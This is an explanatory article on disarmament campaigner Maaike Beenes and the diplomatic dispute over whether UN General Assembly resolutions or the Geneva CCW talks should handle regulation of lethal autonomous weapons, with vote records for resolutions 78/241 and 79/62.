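# Maaike Beenes on UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons

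## Maaike Beenes and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Maaike Beenes is a Dutch disarmament campaigner who worked on nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons at PAX, a peace organisation in Utrecht. Her published work deals with what can be done about weapons when the states that make them do not want to give them up. For autonomous weapons, this problem has led to a dispute about where to negotiate. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a body where one objection can block a decision. Many of them have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where a majority is enough. Governments and other campaigners have argued for that move, while Beenes's signed publications are about the companies that make weapons and the institutions that finance them.

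At PAX she worked in the humanitarian disarmament programme and co-wrote two series of reports on investment in weapons producers: *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, on nuclear weapons, and *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions*. She also took part in the 2017 negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on behalf of PAX and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

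PAX's cluster munition reports illustrate its method. A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area the size of a football stadium, and those that fail to explode lie in the ground like mines. PAX's researchers established which companies still made them, traced the money that banks, insurers and pension funds had put into those companies, and published the names. In May 2017 they counted 166 institutions with US$31 billion invested in six producers. In the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Billions $ invested in producers of globally banned cluster bombs* (2017), Beenes welcomed a promise by the American company Textron to stop production and said that PAX would watch whether it did. Textron and another American producer, Orbital ATK, both stopped. Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018), in *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions*, then found 88 institutions with US$8.7 billion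 invested in seven producers. Much of that fall came from taking the two American companies off the list, so the totals overstate the change in investors' behaviour. Beenes and Uiterwaal attribute the companies' decision at least partly to pressure from the financial sector, though Textron itself had cited difficulty getting export approvals.

Her work on autonomous weapons applied the same approach to a different industry. She co-wrote *Don't be evil?* with lead author Frank Slijper. For this 2019 survey, PAX asked 50 technology companies in 12 countries about their policies. According to PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, the researchers ranked 7 companies as best practice, 22 as a medium concern and 21 as a high concern, based on their technology, their military projects and any public commitment not to contribute to such weapons. The ranking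 reflected what companies were willing to promise at the time, and Google, one of the good examples, dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. The last dated record of Beenes's work at PAX is from November 2019, when Slijper (2019) thanked her for her help in *Slippery Slope*, a report on the arms industry.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Someone switches it on and sets its limits, such as an area and a length of time. Software then compares the sensor data with a stored description of a target, such as the shape or heat of a tank, and the weapon fires when the two match. Whoever launched it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A drone meets this definition if its operator sends it over an area to find and strike vehicles on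 its own, but not if a pilot steers it onto a target by video link, however advanced its navigation. Such weapons are no longer hypothetical. According to Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* (2026), Ukraine reportedly killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024.

UN documents usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but governments have never agreed on what it covers. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) applies it to systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. PAX's *Killer Robots* uses a wider test, the absence of "meaningful human control". For example, an operator who has two seconds to approve each target on a screen does intervene, but has hardly any control. China proposed a narrower definition in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It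 would count only weapons that, among other things, no human can stop after launch and that learn and expand their own abilities in use. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and a ban on it would not cover nearly all the weapons now in development.

Much therefore depends on the definition, and the usual solution is to sort the weapons into two classes. PAX wants to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate the others, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, takes a similar line. In a joint appeal with the UN, it called letting machine learning control autonomous weapons unacceptably dangerous because the software is unpredictable. For the weapons that remain lawful, it asked for limits on the types of target and on the place, duration and scale of an attack, and for a human supervisor who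 can step in and switch the weapon off.

### The convention in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention contains mostly procedure. The rules on weapons are in five protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. The parties can add a protocol when a new weapon appears, which made the CCW an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons.

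They did so in November 2013, when their annual meeting decided to convene talks on the subject (PAX, *Crunch time*, 2019). Informal meetings of experts followed from 2014 to 2016. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the work since 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to all the parties, and campaign groups such as PAX attend as observers. Its latest mandate ran for three years and ended in September 2026. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, describes its task as producing "a set of elements of an instrument". This careful wording leaves open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, and a set of elements is not yet a draft of either.

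Such wording results from the consensus rule, under which a proposal fails if any one state formally objects. A state that dislikes a text can still let it pass by keeping silent. But a new protocol needs consensus at several stages. The parties must agree to set up an expert group and agree on its mandate, and the group must agree on its report. The parties must then agree to open negotiations and, at the end, agree on the text. An objection at any of these stages can block the protocol, and the prospect of one is often enough to make a chair soften a paragraph beforehand. Once the text is agreed, each government decides for itself whether to join, and the protocol enters into force six months after twenty have done so.

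Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) reports that at the autumn 2021 session most of the parties called for a new treaty or protocol that would legally bind the states that joined it. A minority answered that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. A majority vote would have opened negotiations, but the talks required consensus, so the minority's opposition was enough to leave the law unchanged. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, observes that the consensus rule lets individual great powers block decisions, and that those powers are reluctant to accept limits on a technology they expect to give them a military advantage.

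The consensus rule still has advantages. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the CCW, in large part because other states cannot outvote them there on matters of national defence. Consensus also produced the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, which the parties adopted before any army had put such a weapon into regular use. The United States, Russia and China have all joined it. Campaigners often cite the protocol as proof that states can prohibit a weapon in advance, but it is a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons than it looks. Few armed forces had built their plans around blinding people, while several are now building theirs around autonomy.

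### Voting in New York

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly, and the five permanent members of the Security Council cannot use their veto there. More than sixty UN members are not parties to the CCW and have no say in its decisions. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which includes all members and approves drafts by a simple majority of those voting. The full Assembly then votes. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority at this stage for recommendations on peace and security and for other important questions. Abstentions do not count as votes.

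Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, reports that 166 states voted for the General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, 3 voted against and 15 abstained. Russia and Belarus, two of the three opponents, are also parties to the CCW, so either could have blocked the same text alone in Geneva.

A General Assembly majority can only recommend what states do about their weapons, and its recommendations do not bind even the states that voted for them. The Assembly can, however, decide what the UN itself does, including convening a conference to negotiate a treaty and setting its terms. It can also adopt a finished text. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Within days supporters took the text to the Assembly, which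 adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty seven years later.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, whether it is negotiated in New York or Geneva. Israel, for example, is a party to the CCW but not to its protocol on incendiary weapons. If the talks moved to the General Assembly, Russia and the United States could no longer prevent other states from writing rules for themselves, but a majority still could not impose those rules on either country. The real disagreement is over whether such rules are worth having, and most of the evidence comes from three earlier treaties.

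### Three treaties without the main military powers

Humanitarian disarmament seeks to ban or limit weapons because of the harm they do to people, usually through coalitions of willing states and campaign groups. Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues (2023), in *Humanitarian Disarmament*, contrast it with an older kind of arms control that puts the security of states first. A treaty meant to balance rival arsenals is pointless unless the rivals join, but a group of willing states can begin without them if the aim is to reduce injuries and make a weapon disreputable.

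The first of the three treaties grew out of a disappointing result in the CCW. In 1996 its parties tightened their protocol on mines but still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines that self-destruct after a time or lie in fenced and guarded fields. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a vote, and refused the exceptions the United States asked for. In December 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India did not.

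A ban on cluster munitions came about the same way ten years later. When the CCW's review conference of November 2006 failed to agree to negotiate a ban, Norway announced its own process, and in May 2008 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, again without the United States, Russia or China. By November 2018 104 states were parties and another 16 had signed. Beenes and Uiterwaal's figures give some indication of how far such a treaty influences companies and investors outside its member states. Of the 88 investors they found, only 7 were headquartered in states that had joined, and the two companies that gave up production were both American. The convention also forbids its members to help anyone make the weapons, and 35 states had declared that this covers investment. But pressure through banks and reputations does little to restrain a government at war. Russia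 and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied Ukraine with them in 2023.

The nuclear ban treaty, which Beenes took part in negotiating, is the only one of the three to have come through the General Assembly. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35 to convene a conference, which met in New York the following year and could decide by a two-thirds majority. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands, where PAX had collected more than 45,000 signatures to force a parliamentary debate on a national ban. The conference adopted the treaty on July 7, 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against.

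Evans (2021), in *Questioning the status of the treaty on the prohibition of nuclear weapons*, doubts whether the nuclear ban belongs with the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so nobody has dismantled a warhead under it. The older treaties have lost members, however. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat they see from Russia. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners, acknowledges that rivalry between states and disregard for international law have made disarmament work harder.

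Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that PAX helped found in 2013 and that now has more than 200 member organisations, has kept to the approach regardless. In a brief for governments, the coalition urged them to turn the elements discussed in Geneva into law, and to go ahead without any states that would not take part (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

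## The argument for moving the talks to the General Assembly

No signed text by Beenes on the General Assembly is known, so the argument for moving the talks there comes from others. Beatrice Fihn, who headed ICAN during the nuclear ban negotiations, made it in August 2024 in Spoiler Alert's *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a newsletter post about a new report by the UN Secretary-General. Fihn argued that the CCW cannot agree on anything while it decides by consensus. Most other bodies where governments have discussed the weapons, including the Security Council and the Human Rights Council, have a restricted membership and a narrow focus. Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, which can also take up any aspect of the subject. Fihn thought time was short because staying in the CCW meant letting companies build the weapons and armies use them. She therefore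 argued that the 27 governments that had led the Assembly's first resolution on the subject should introduce another that October and start negotiating a treaty.

The Secretary-General had recommended only that the Assembly take up the subject in parallel with the existing talks. The difference is important because some of the arguments for the Assembly support only adding a second forum, and a government can accept those without abandoning the Geneva talks.

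### One objection against a majority

Critics of consensus complain that it wastes time as well as preventing work on treaties from starting. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes two disputes that took up time but had nothing to do with what a treaty should contain. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day expert meeting, saying that sanctions kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The parties spent two days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions with no official standing. In July most of them wanted the expert group to meet for 20 days the following year. Russia and a few others disagreed, and the session ended without settling whether it would meet for 20 days or 10.

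Human Rights Watch also argues that the rule is unequal in practice. Any party may object, but a small state that blocks a decision risks alienating an ally it depends on, while a great power risks much less. PAX likewise blames a small minority for the lack of progress in Geneva and says this is why interest in the Assembly is growing.

Russia or Belarus alone could have blocked the December 2024 resolution in Geneva, but it passed in the General Assembly with 98 percent of the votes cast. It would still have had 86 percent if every UN member that did not support it had voted no.

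However, the 166 states in favour voted for two days of informal talks, not for a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) put support for negotiating a treaty at more than 120 countries. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. The lower figure may reflect a stricter test, since it is easier to favour a treaty in general than to agree to start work on one. With 120 votes in favour, 61 against would prevent a two-thirds majority. With 76 in favour, 39 against would be enough, and the resolution that convened the nuclear ban conference drew 35 votes against. A majority for a treaty conference is therefore likely, but less certain than the 2024 vote suggests.

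Opponents also have influence in New York, even though they have no veto there. In *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, Elizabeth Minor (2024), an adviser at the British campaign group Article 36, attributes the two-day limit to a coordinated push by states that wanted no discussions outside the CCW. She describes these states as relatively few, many with known military ambitions for autonomous weapons. The sponsors had more votes than they needed but still settled for less than some supporters wanted. Sponsors who hope for a large majority, or for military powers to cooperate later, have reason to compromise under any voting rule.

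### Three precedents

Human Rights Watch based its 2022 recommendation on the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. It found that all three processes had a common purpose, decisions by vote, a firm deadline and broad participation. It also found that the CCW lacked the first three and that broad participation there was becoming less reliable.

The organisers of the landmine talks secured the common purpose by controlling who could take part. To join the first conference in Ottawa, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. To negotiate the final text in Oslo, it had to sign a second declaration, agreed in Brussels, that committed it to finishing by the end of 1997. Governments that would not sign could attend as observers. The cluster munition talks used a similar pledge, drawn up in Wellington. Most states that opposed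 a ban therefore excluded themselves before the bargaining began, and the remaining participants could argue about details.

All three conferences could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. The landmine and cluster munition conferences never used the rule, but Human Rights Watch thinks the prospect of a vote made delegations more willing to compromise. The rule was decisive at the nuclear conference, because under consensus the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the treaty, could have blocked it. The three processes took between seven and fifteen months from launch to adoption, whereas the CCW had already discussed autonomous weapons for more than eight years.

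The comparison is persuasive about what helps states reach a treaty, but it includes only processes that produced one, so it cannot show how often states leave a consensus forum and fail. It is also weaker evidence for the General Assembly than for leaving Geneva, because two of the three processes ran outside the UN. Human Rights Watch recommends either going outside the UN or using the Assembly, without choosing between them. It also notes a drawback of the one Assembly process. The nuclear conference excluded campaigners and the ICRC from the closed meetings where states settled the final text, whereas campaigners had sat in on the earlier negotiations with almost the same standing as governments.

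A conference convened by the Assembly is normally open to every UN member, so its organisers cannot require a pledge as a condition of attending. This did not harm the nuclear talks because the opponents stayed away. If Russia or the United States joined negotiations on autonomous weapons, it could not veto the result, but it could use up time and press wavering governments to weaken the text.

### Who takes part, and what they may discuss

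The Assembly's wider membership brings in states that have little voice in Geneva. Minor mentions the Caribbean and Pacific countries, which have shown a strong interest in regulating the weapons. Many of them are not parties to the CCW or have no diplomats in Geneva. In a statement to the CCW parties, Stop Killer Robots (2024) called the participation of such states long overdue.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, answered this point in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, his briefing to the New York consultations in May 2025. He told the delegates that any UN member was welcome to attend the Geneva meetings as an observer or, better still, to join the convention. This removes the legal barrier, but observers have no part in the decision. A small foreign ministry must also find the money to send someone to Geneva, while nearly every government already has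 a mission in New York.

In den Bosch also credited campaigners, academics and the ICRC with a crucial part in the Geneva discussions. Their access has sometimes depended on the chair. In July 2022 Russia and India interrupted a campaign group that was commenting on the draft report, arguing that the group had no right to speak on it. The United States and many other states defended the group, and the chair let it continue. Russia tried again on the last day without success.

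The CCW's limits on subject matter are harder to defend. The CCW is part of the law of war, and its expert group has concentrated on whether an attack by an autonomous weapon would comply with that law. A CCW protocol would not normally cover a gun that a border force installed in peacetime to fire on people by itself. Such a gun would raise questions of human rights law, which allows the police to kill only as a last resort to protect life. In resolution 79/62, the Assembly affirmed that human rights law and criminal law apply to autonomous weapons as well (UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024)).

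Minor regards bias as the clearest example of what the Geneva talks leave out. A system that recognises people from sensor data may work less well on some groups than on others, or someone may set it to look for a particular group. Minor thinks a serious response has to consider banning all autonomous weapons that target people. At the end of 2024, the rolling text (the chair's evolving draft of elements for an instrument) did not explicitly address such weapons.

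Autonomous weapons also face an ethical objection that would remain even if they complied with the law. During the Assembly's first debate on a resolution, in November 2023, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) also records the view that even an algorithm that could determine what is legal could never determine what is ethical. If this is right, better software would not resolve the objection, and a forum that considers only legality would overlook it.

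In den Bosch largely conceded the point about scope. He explained that the expert group had a narrow mandate because the matter was urgent and the group had few meeting days, and he welcomed other meetings that took up what it left out. The narrow mandate is a reason to hold additional talks, but it does not show that the negotiations themselves should move. A treaty that covered policing and discrimination as well as warfare would probably also take longer to write, and the campaigners insist on speed.

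### Delay and duplication

Campaigners had threatened to leave Geneva long before the Assembly took up the subject. At a CCW consultation in June 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) told governments that if they would not negotiate there, the states that wanted a treaty would find another way to get one. According to its 2022 report, every further year of talks gives developers more time to perfect the weapons and bring them to market, and a government that already has the weapons has more to lose from a ban. Minor adds that the CCW parties can renew their discussions indefinitely under different names. A state that wants no rules can therefore avoid them by prolonging the talks, even if it never wins the argument.

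In den Bosch thought the time was well spent. He said in 2025 that he preferred a lasting agreement that included everybody to a "quick fix" that few of the main military states would support. This preference is reasonable if such an agreement is reached, but the review conference of November 2026 did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

Other governments worried that two sets of talks would duplicate each other's work or give someone an excuse to abandon the first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, the Secretary-General's report recorded a split between states that wanted to keep the subject solely in the CCW and states that preferred to pursue a treaty elsewhere. Some supporters of a treaty also told Human Rights Watch privately that they feared appearing to act in bad faith after years of urging the CCW to do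 more. Human Rights Watch replied that nothing prevented work in both places, and that in 2019 the CCW parties had called their convention "an appropriate framework" for the issue, which did not make it the only one.

The Netherlands shows how a government could hold both positions. The members of parliament van Dijk and Hammelburg (2022) proposed a motion asking the government to work for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, "if necessary outside the CCW", because a single country could block decisions there. Parliament rejected it that December, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022). Less than a year later the Netherlands was among the 27 sponsors of the Assembly's first resolution, and a Dutch diplomat later chaired the group in Geneva. The two days of consultations in New York also duplicated little of the Geneva group's work. Full treaty negotiations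 would duplicate more, which would be especially hard on small delegations that would have to staff both.

By August 2026, even the Stop Killer Robots campaign had stopped insisting on a particular forum. It told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the procedural route, and that one year would be enough to complete them.

### A treaty without the main producers

The most serious objection to the Assembly route is that rules written without the major military powers, though perhaps stricter, would bind mostly countries that were not going to build autonomous weapons anyway. All those powers are in the CCW, as in den Bosch reminded the New York meeting, and its expert group can draw on people who know how armed forces use these systems. He thinks many states, if not all, want some of the capabilities that the weapons could provide.

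Minor concedes that an effective treaty needs the participation of states with military interests in autonomy, and notes that some of them have acknowledged a need for common rules. But Minor argues that the CCW cannot deliver even the restrictions those states would accept. Human Rights Watch is less worried about states staying away. It notes that two-thirds of the countries that had made or used cluster munitions took part in the talks on banning them, and that the absence of nuclear-armed states from the 2017 conference made it easier to agree on an ambitious text.

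That text is now the usual example of the approach's limits. Heather Williams, a nuclear policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, points out in *On Theories of Change* (2026) that the allies of the nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the treaty too. Williams explains that its supporters hope the stigma of a ban will eventually change customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Customary law can bind a state that never signed the treaty. But a state that has objected to a new rule from the start is generally exempt, and the nuclear powers have objected loudly.

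Williams also criticises stigma for putting pressure on democracies, where voters and journalists can embarrass a government, and finds this tone-deaf when authoritarian states are working together more closely. The study relies on interviews with American officials and deliberately presents their side. Still, more than 70 countries have joined the treaty, and Williams thinks that treating it as irrelevant would carry risks for the United States and its alliances.

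Campaigners answer that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even in countries that don't join it. Beenes's evidence for this concerns nuclear weapons. In *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a talk in Basel in April 2019, Beenes described how investors had changed their policies after the nuclear ban. Banks in NATO countries used to exclude only companies that supplied states outside the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India. They regarded the American, British and French arsenals as legitimate and the companies behind them as acceptable investments. In January 2018, six months after the conference adopted the ban, the Dutch pension fund ABP decided to exclude all producers of nuclear weapons. KBC, Belgium's largest bank, did the same soon afterwards. Neither the Dutch nor the Belgian government had joined the treaty. Beenes explained the change partly in practical terms, saying that financial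 institutions like guidance from states on what is acceptable, and a treaty gives them a text on which to base a policy.

The timing supports this account but does not prove that the ban caused the decisions. Beenes reported that 329 institutions still had US$525 billion invested in the 20 main producers, while only 23 had policies that excluded such companies completely. Those 20 companies worked on the arsenals of France, India, Britain and the United States. PAX could find little information about the other arsenals, in which private firms were often much less involved. Investor pressure therefore has the bias that Williams describes, since it works best on countries with private arms companies and open accounts. Beenes called divestment one tool among several and "not a fix all solution".

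Autonomous weapons are in one respect a better target for such pressure than nuclear missiles, because many of the companies involved also sell software or electronics to civilian customers and have a reputation to protect with them. But the two-tier approach would leave some autonomous weapons lawful, and stigma is of little help with regulation. It can make people ashamed to own a landmine, but it is unlikely to make a government outside the treaty limit how long a lawful drone may search for targets, or over how large an area. Breaches would also be hard to expose. An inspector can recognise a cluster bomb from its remains, but may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or the drone's software chose the target.

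## What the 2023 and 2024 resolutions set in motion

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the Secretary-General for a report. In a second resolution a year later, it called a two-day meeting to discuss that report. Governments could support each step without committing to a treaty, which helps explain why both resolutions passed by large majorities.

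### The call for a treaty by 2026

The 2026 deadline came from the Secretary-General, António Guterres, not from governments. In July 2023 he published *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper on international security. Stop Killer Robots welcomed its recommendation that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Read literally, this wording would ban only weapons that meet both conditions. Humanitarian law already forbids armies to use weapons that cannot comply with it, so the ban would add less than it seems to.

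On October 5, 2023, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly asked world leaders to open negotiations and finish them by 2026. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked states to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and described the targeting of people by machines as a moral line that humanity must not cross. They argued that existing law sets general rules for all weapons, but that states can disagree about how those rules apply to autonomous ones. They credited the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly with laying the foundation for a treaty, but did not say which of them should negotiate it. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, still asking for negotiations to begin, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

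Only governments can start negotiations, so Guterres and Spoljaric could not. Austria was already collecting support for a General Assembly resolution, and Human Rights Watch reported at the time of the first appeal that at least ten other countries were sponsoring the draft. But Austria's draft was much more cautious than the appeal.

### Resolution 78/241

In resolution 78/241, the UN General Assembly stressed the urgent need to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, "in particular through" the expert group in Geneva. It asked Secretary-General Guterres to collect governments' views, invite comments from the ICRC, campaign groups, scientists and industry, and report the following year. The report was to cover humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions, as well as the role of humans in the use of force. The Assembly also put the subject on the provisional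 agenda of its next session, which gave supporters a set time to propose further steps.

The resolution contains no definition of an autonomous weapon, no prohibition and no call for negotiations. The Assembly recognised Guterres's efforts in the New Agenda for Peace but left out the 2026 deadline. It referred to the role of humans but not to human control, and it acknowledged that new technologies could sometimes help to protect civilians. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) welcomed the result while conceding that the text stopped short of calling for negotiations.

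The draft, called L.56, had 43 sponsors, including Austria, when the First Committee voted on it on November 1, 2023. Members first held separate votes on 11 of its paragraphs. No state voted against asking for the report, but 16 abstained, including South Africa, which said that the CCW parties had already made their views known in Geneva. Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against inviting outside organisations to contribute and against returning to the subject the next year. India cast the only vote against affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons.

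The committee then approved the whole draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, Russia accused the sponsors of trying to undermine the expert group. It also called the text one-sided, arguing that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators and help to fight terrorists. Russia opposed any binding treaty and any moratorium. India wanted the Geneva group to continue working on a common definition, and considered a second process a waste of effort and resources. The summary records no explanation from the other three opponents.

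China abstained, partly because the text confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". The difference matters because China's own narrow definition leaves the first category almost empty, but not the second. Iran also complained of an unclear definition, and objected to the draft's praise for conferences that had excluded some states. Türkiye agreed that weapons without meaningful human control conflict with humanitarian law, but thought existing law should be enough to deal with them. Human Rights Watch points out that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which supported the resolution, were investing heavily in such weapons.

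Military interest does not fully explain the voting, however, because the United States voted in favour. Its representative saw value in a report that took account of every member's views, but rejected a parallel process or anything else that might weaken the Geneva group's central role. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also voted yes but said the work belonged in the CCW. Brazil and Indonesia, by contrast, supported the resolution because it brought in countries that had not taken part in Geneva. The 164 votes therefore show wide support for a report, but are little evidence of whether or where governments wanted to negotiate.

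The full Assembly adopted the resolution on December 22 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Niger had moved from opposing to abstaining. Support fell mostly because members were absent; the UN General Assembly's record lists 26 as not voting, including Antigua and Barbuda, one of the sponsors.

### The Secretary-General's report

The UN wrote to governments on February 1, 2024, and published the report on August 6. Human Rights Watch reported 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups. The printed annexes contain only 46 replies from governments and the European Union, and 29 from others, including PAX. The difference is probably because the UN had promised to post on its website any replies that arrived after May 25.

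Countries outnumbered submissions because some governments wrote jointly. For example, twenty-two Latin American and European states submitted a declaration from their March 2023 summit that called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. Costa Rica and Guatemala signed that declaration and a second joint reply, and each also sent its own reply.

Campaigners often cite the finding that 47 of the 58 submissions supported some form of prohibition or regulation. Automated Decision Research, a project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, produced this figure for the campaign's *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024), and it does not appear in Guterres's report. It counts submissions rather than countries, so Costa Rica and Guatemala could each be counted three times. The category is also very broad, and would include both a government that wanted a few limits on use and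 one that wanted a complete ban. Stop Killer Robots found less agreement on more specific questions. Thirty-six submissions supported a standard of human control, and only 12 mentioned the need to ban weapons that target people, the line that Guterres and Spoljaric said humanity must not cross. According to the Arms Control Association, the campaign's own analysis found that China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States either opposed a treaty or were undecided.

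In his report to the UN General Assembly, Guterres kept the states' views separate from his own. The summary of their views uses phrases such as "many States" and "several States" instead of names or totals. By this rough measure, the Geneva group was still popular. Many states considered it the appropriate forum, while several saw value in discussing the subject in the Assembly. The proposal for the Assembly to begin treaty negotiations is introduced only with "the view was expressed", a phrase that UN drafters usually reserve for one delegation or a handful.

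The states also disagreed about what a treaty should cover. Several wanted to exclude certain missile defence systems, which armies had used for decades and follow fixed rules instead of estimating probabilities. Others wanted rules for every weapon that selects its own targets. The summary lists military benefits that some governments expected, such as greater precision and fewer mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state. It also includes fears that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to start, reach terrorist groups or carry nuclear warheads. One suggestion was a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons until states had adopted a treaty.

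Guterres gave his own conclusions in the last six paragraphs. He repeated the call for a treaty by 2026, almost word for word from the New Agenda for Peace, and wrote of "widespread recognition" that human control is essential. He urged the Geneva group to complete its work as soon as possible and asked other states to join the CCW or attend as observers. Citing the Assembly's wide membership and scope, he encouraged it to continue considering the subject and suggested that states could hold informal consultations.

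These recommendations were not enough to meet the deadline. The Geneva group still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and informal consultations cannot adopt one. To finish by the end of 2026, governments would have had to authorise negotiations almost immediately, but Guterres did not ask the Assembly to do so. Human Rights Watch did, arguing that the deadline required states to open negotiations in a new forum.

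### Resolution 79/62

Austria introduced a second draft, L.77, that autumn. In resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly followed Guterres's suggestion and arranged two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry. They were meant to consider his report and improve understanding of the issues, including those the Geneva group had not discussed in detail. The consultations were also to support that group's mandate, include remarks from its chair and, if possible, follow one of its sessions. The Assembly also asked the group to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025.

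The two-tier approach appears only once, in the preamble, where the Assembly noted Guterres's repeated calls for a treaty "with prohibitions and regulations". In UN drafting, noting a proposal means neither accepting nor rejecting it. The sentence again omits the year 2026. The Assembly's firmest statement on prohibition was that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which the CCW parties had already agreed on in Geneva.

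The sponsors had wanted a stronger resolution. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) reports that Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of disarmament, regretted that the final text allowed only two days and did not focus more clearly on writing rules. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) blames a small number of "highly-militarised states" that demanded a narrower resolution. Human Rights Watch (2024) says that the United States in particular vigorously opposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. Acheson (2024), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 22, No. 6*, a newsletter of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, accuses France, Britain and the United States of weakening the resolution.

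All these accounts come from supporters of a stronger text, and none gives the number of days first proposed, so the size of the concession is hard to judge. They do fit Minor's description of a coordinated push, and they suggest how it worked. A government can ask for changes in return for its vote while that vote is still in doubt, and France, Britain and the United States all eventually voted for the resolution. Russia had voted against the first resolution and seemed certain to do so again, so it had less to bargain with, and it could not prevent the consultations.

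The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) described inclusivity as a pretext for starting parallel talks in New York. Russia saw no "added value" in these talks, since states outside the CCW could already attend in Geneva. It also objected to artificial deadlines and to the emphasis on ethics and human rights, and maintained that existing law did not need adapting. Acheson notes that Russia took a different position on weapons in outer space at the same session, calling it unacceptable to suggest that states would merely reaffirm existing law.

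| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 1, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| General Assembly, December 22, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| First Committee, November 5, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| General Assembly, December 2, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

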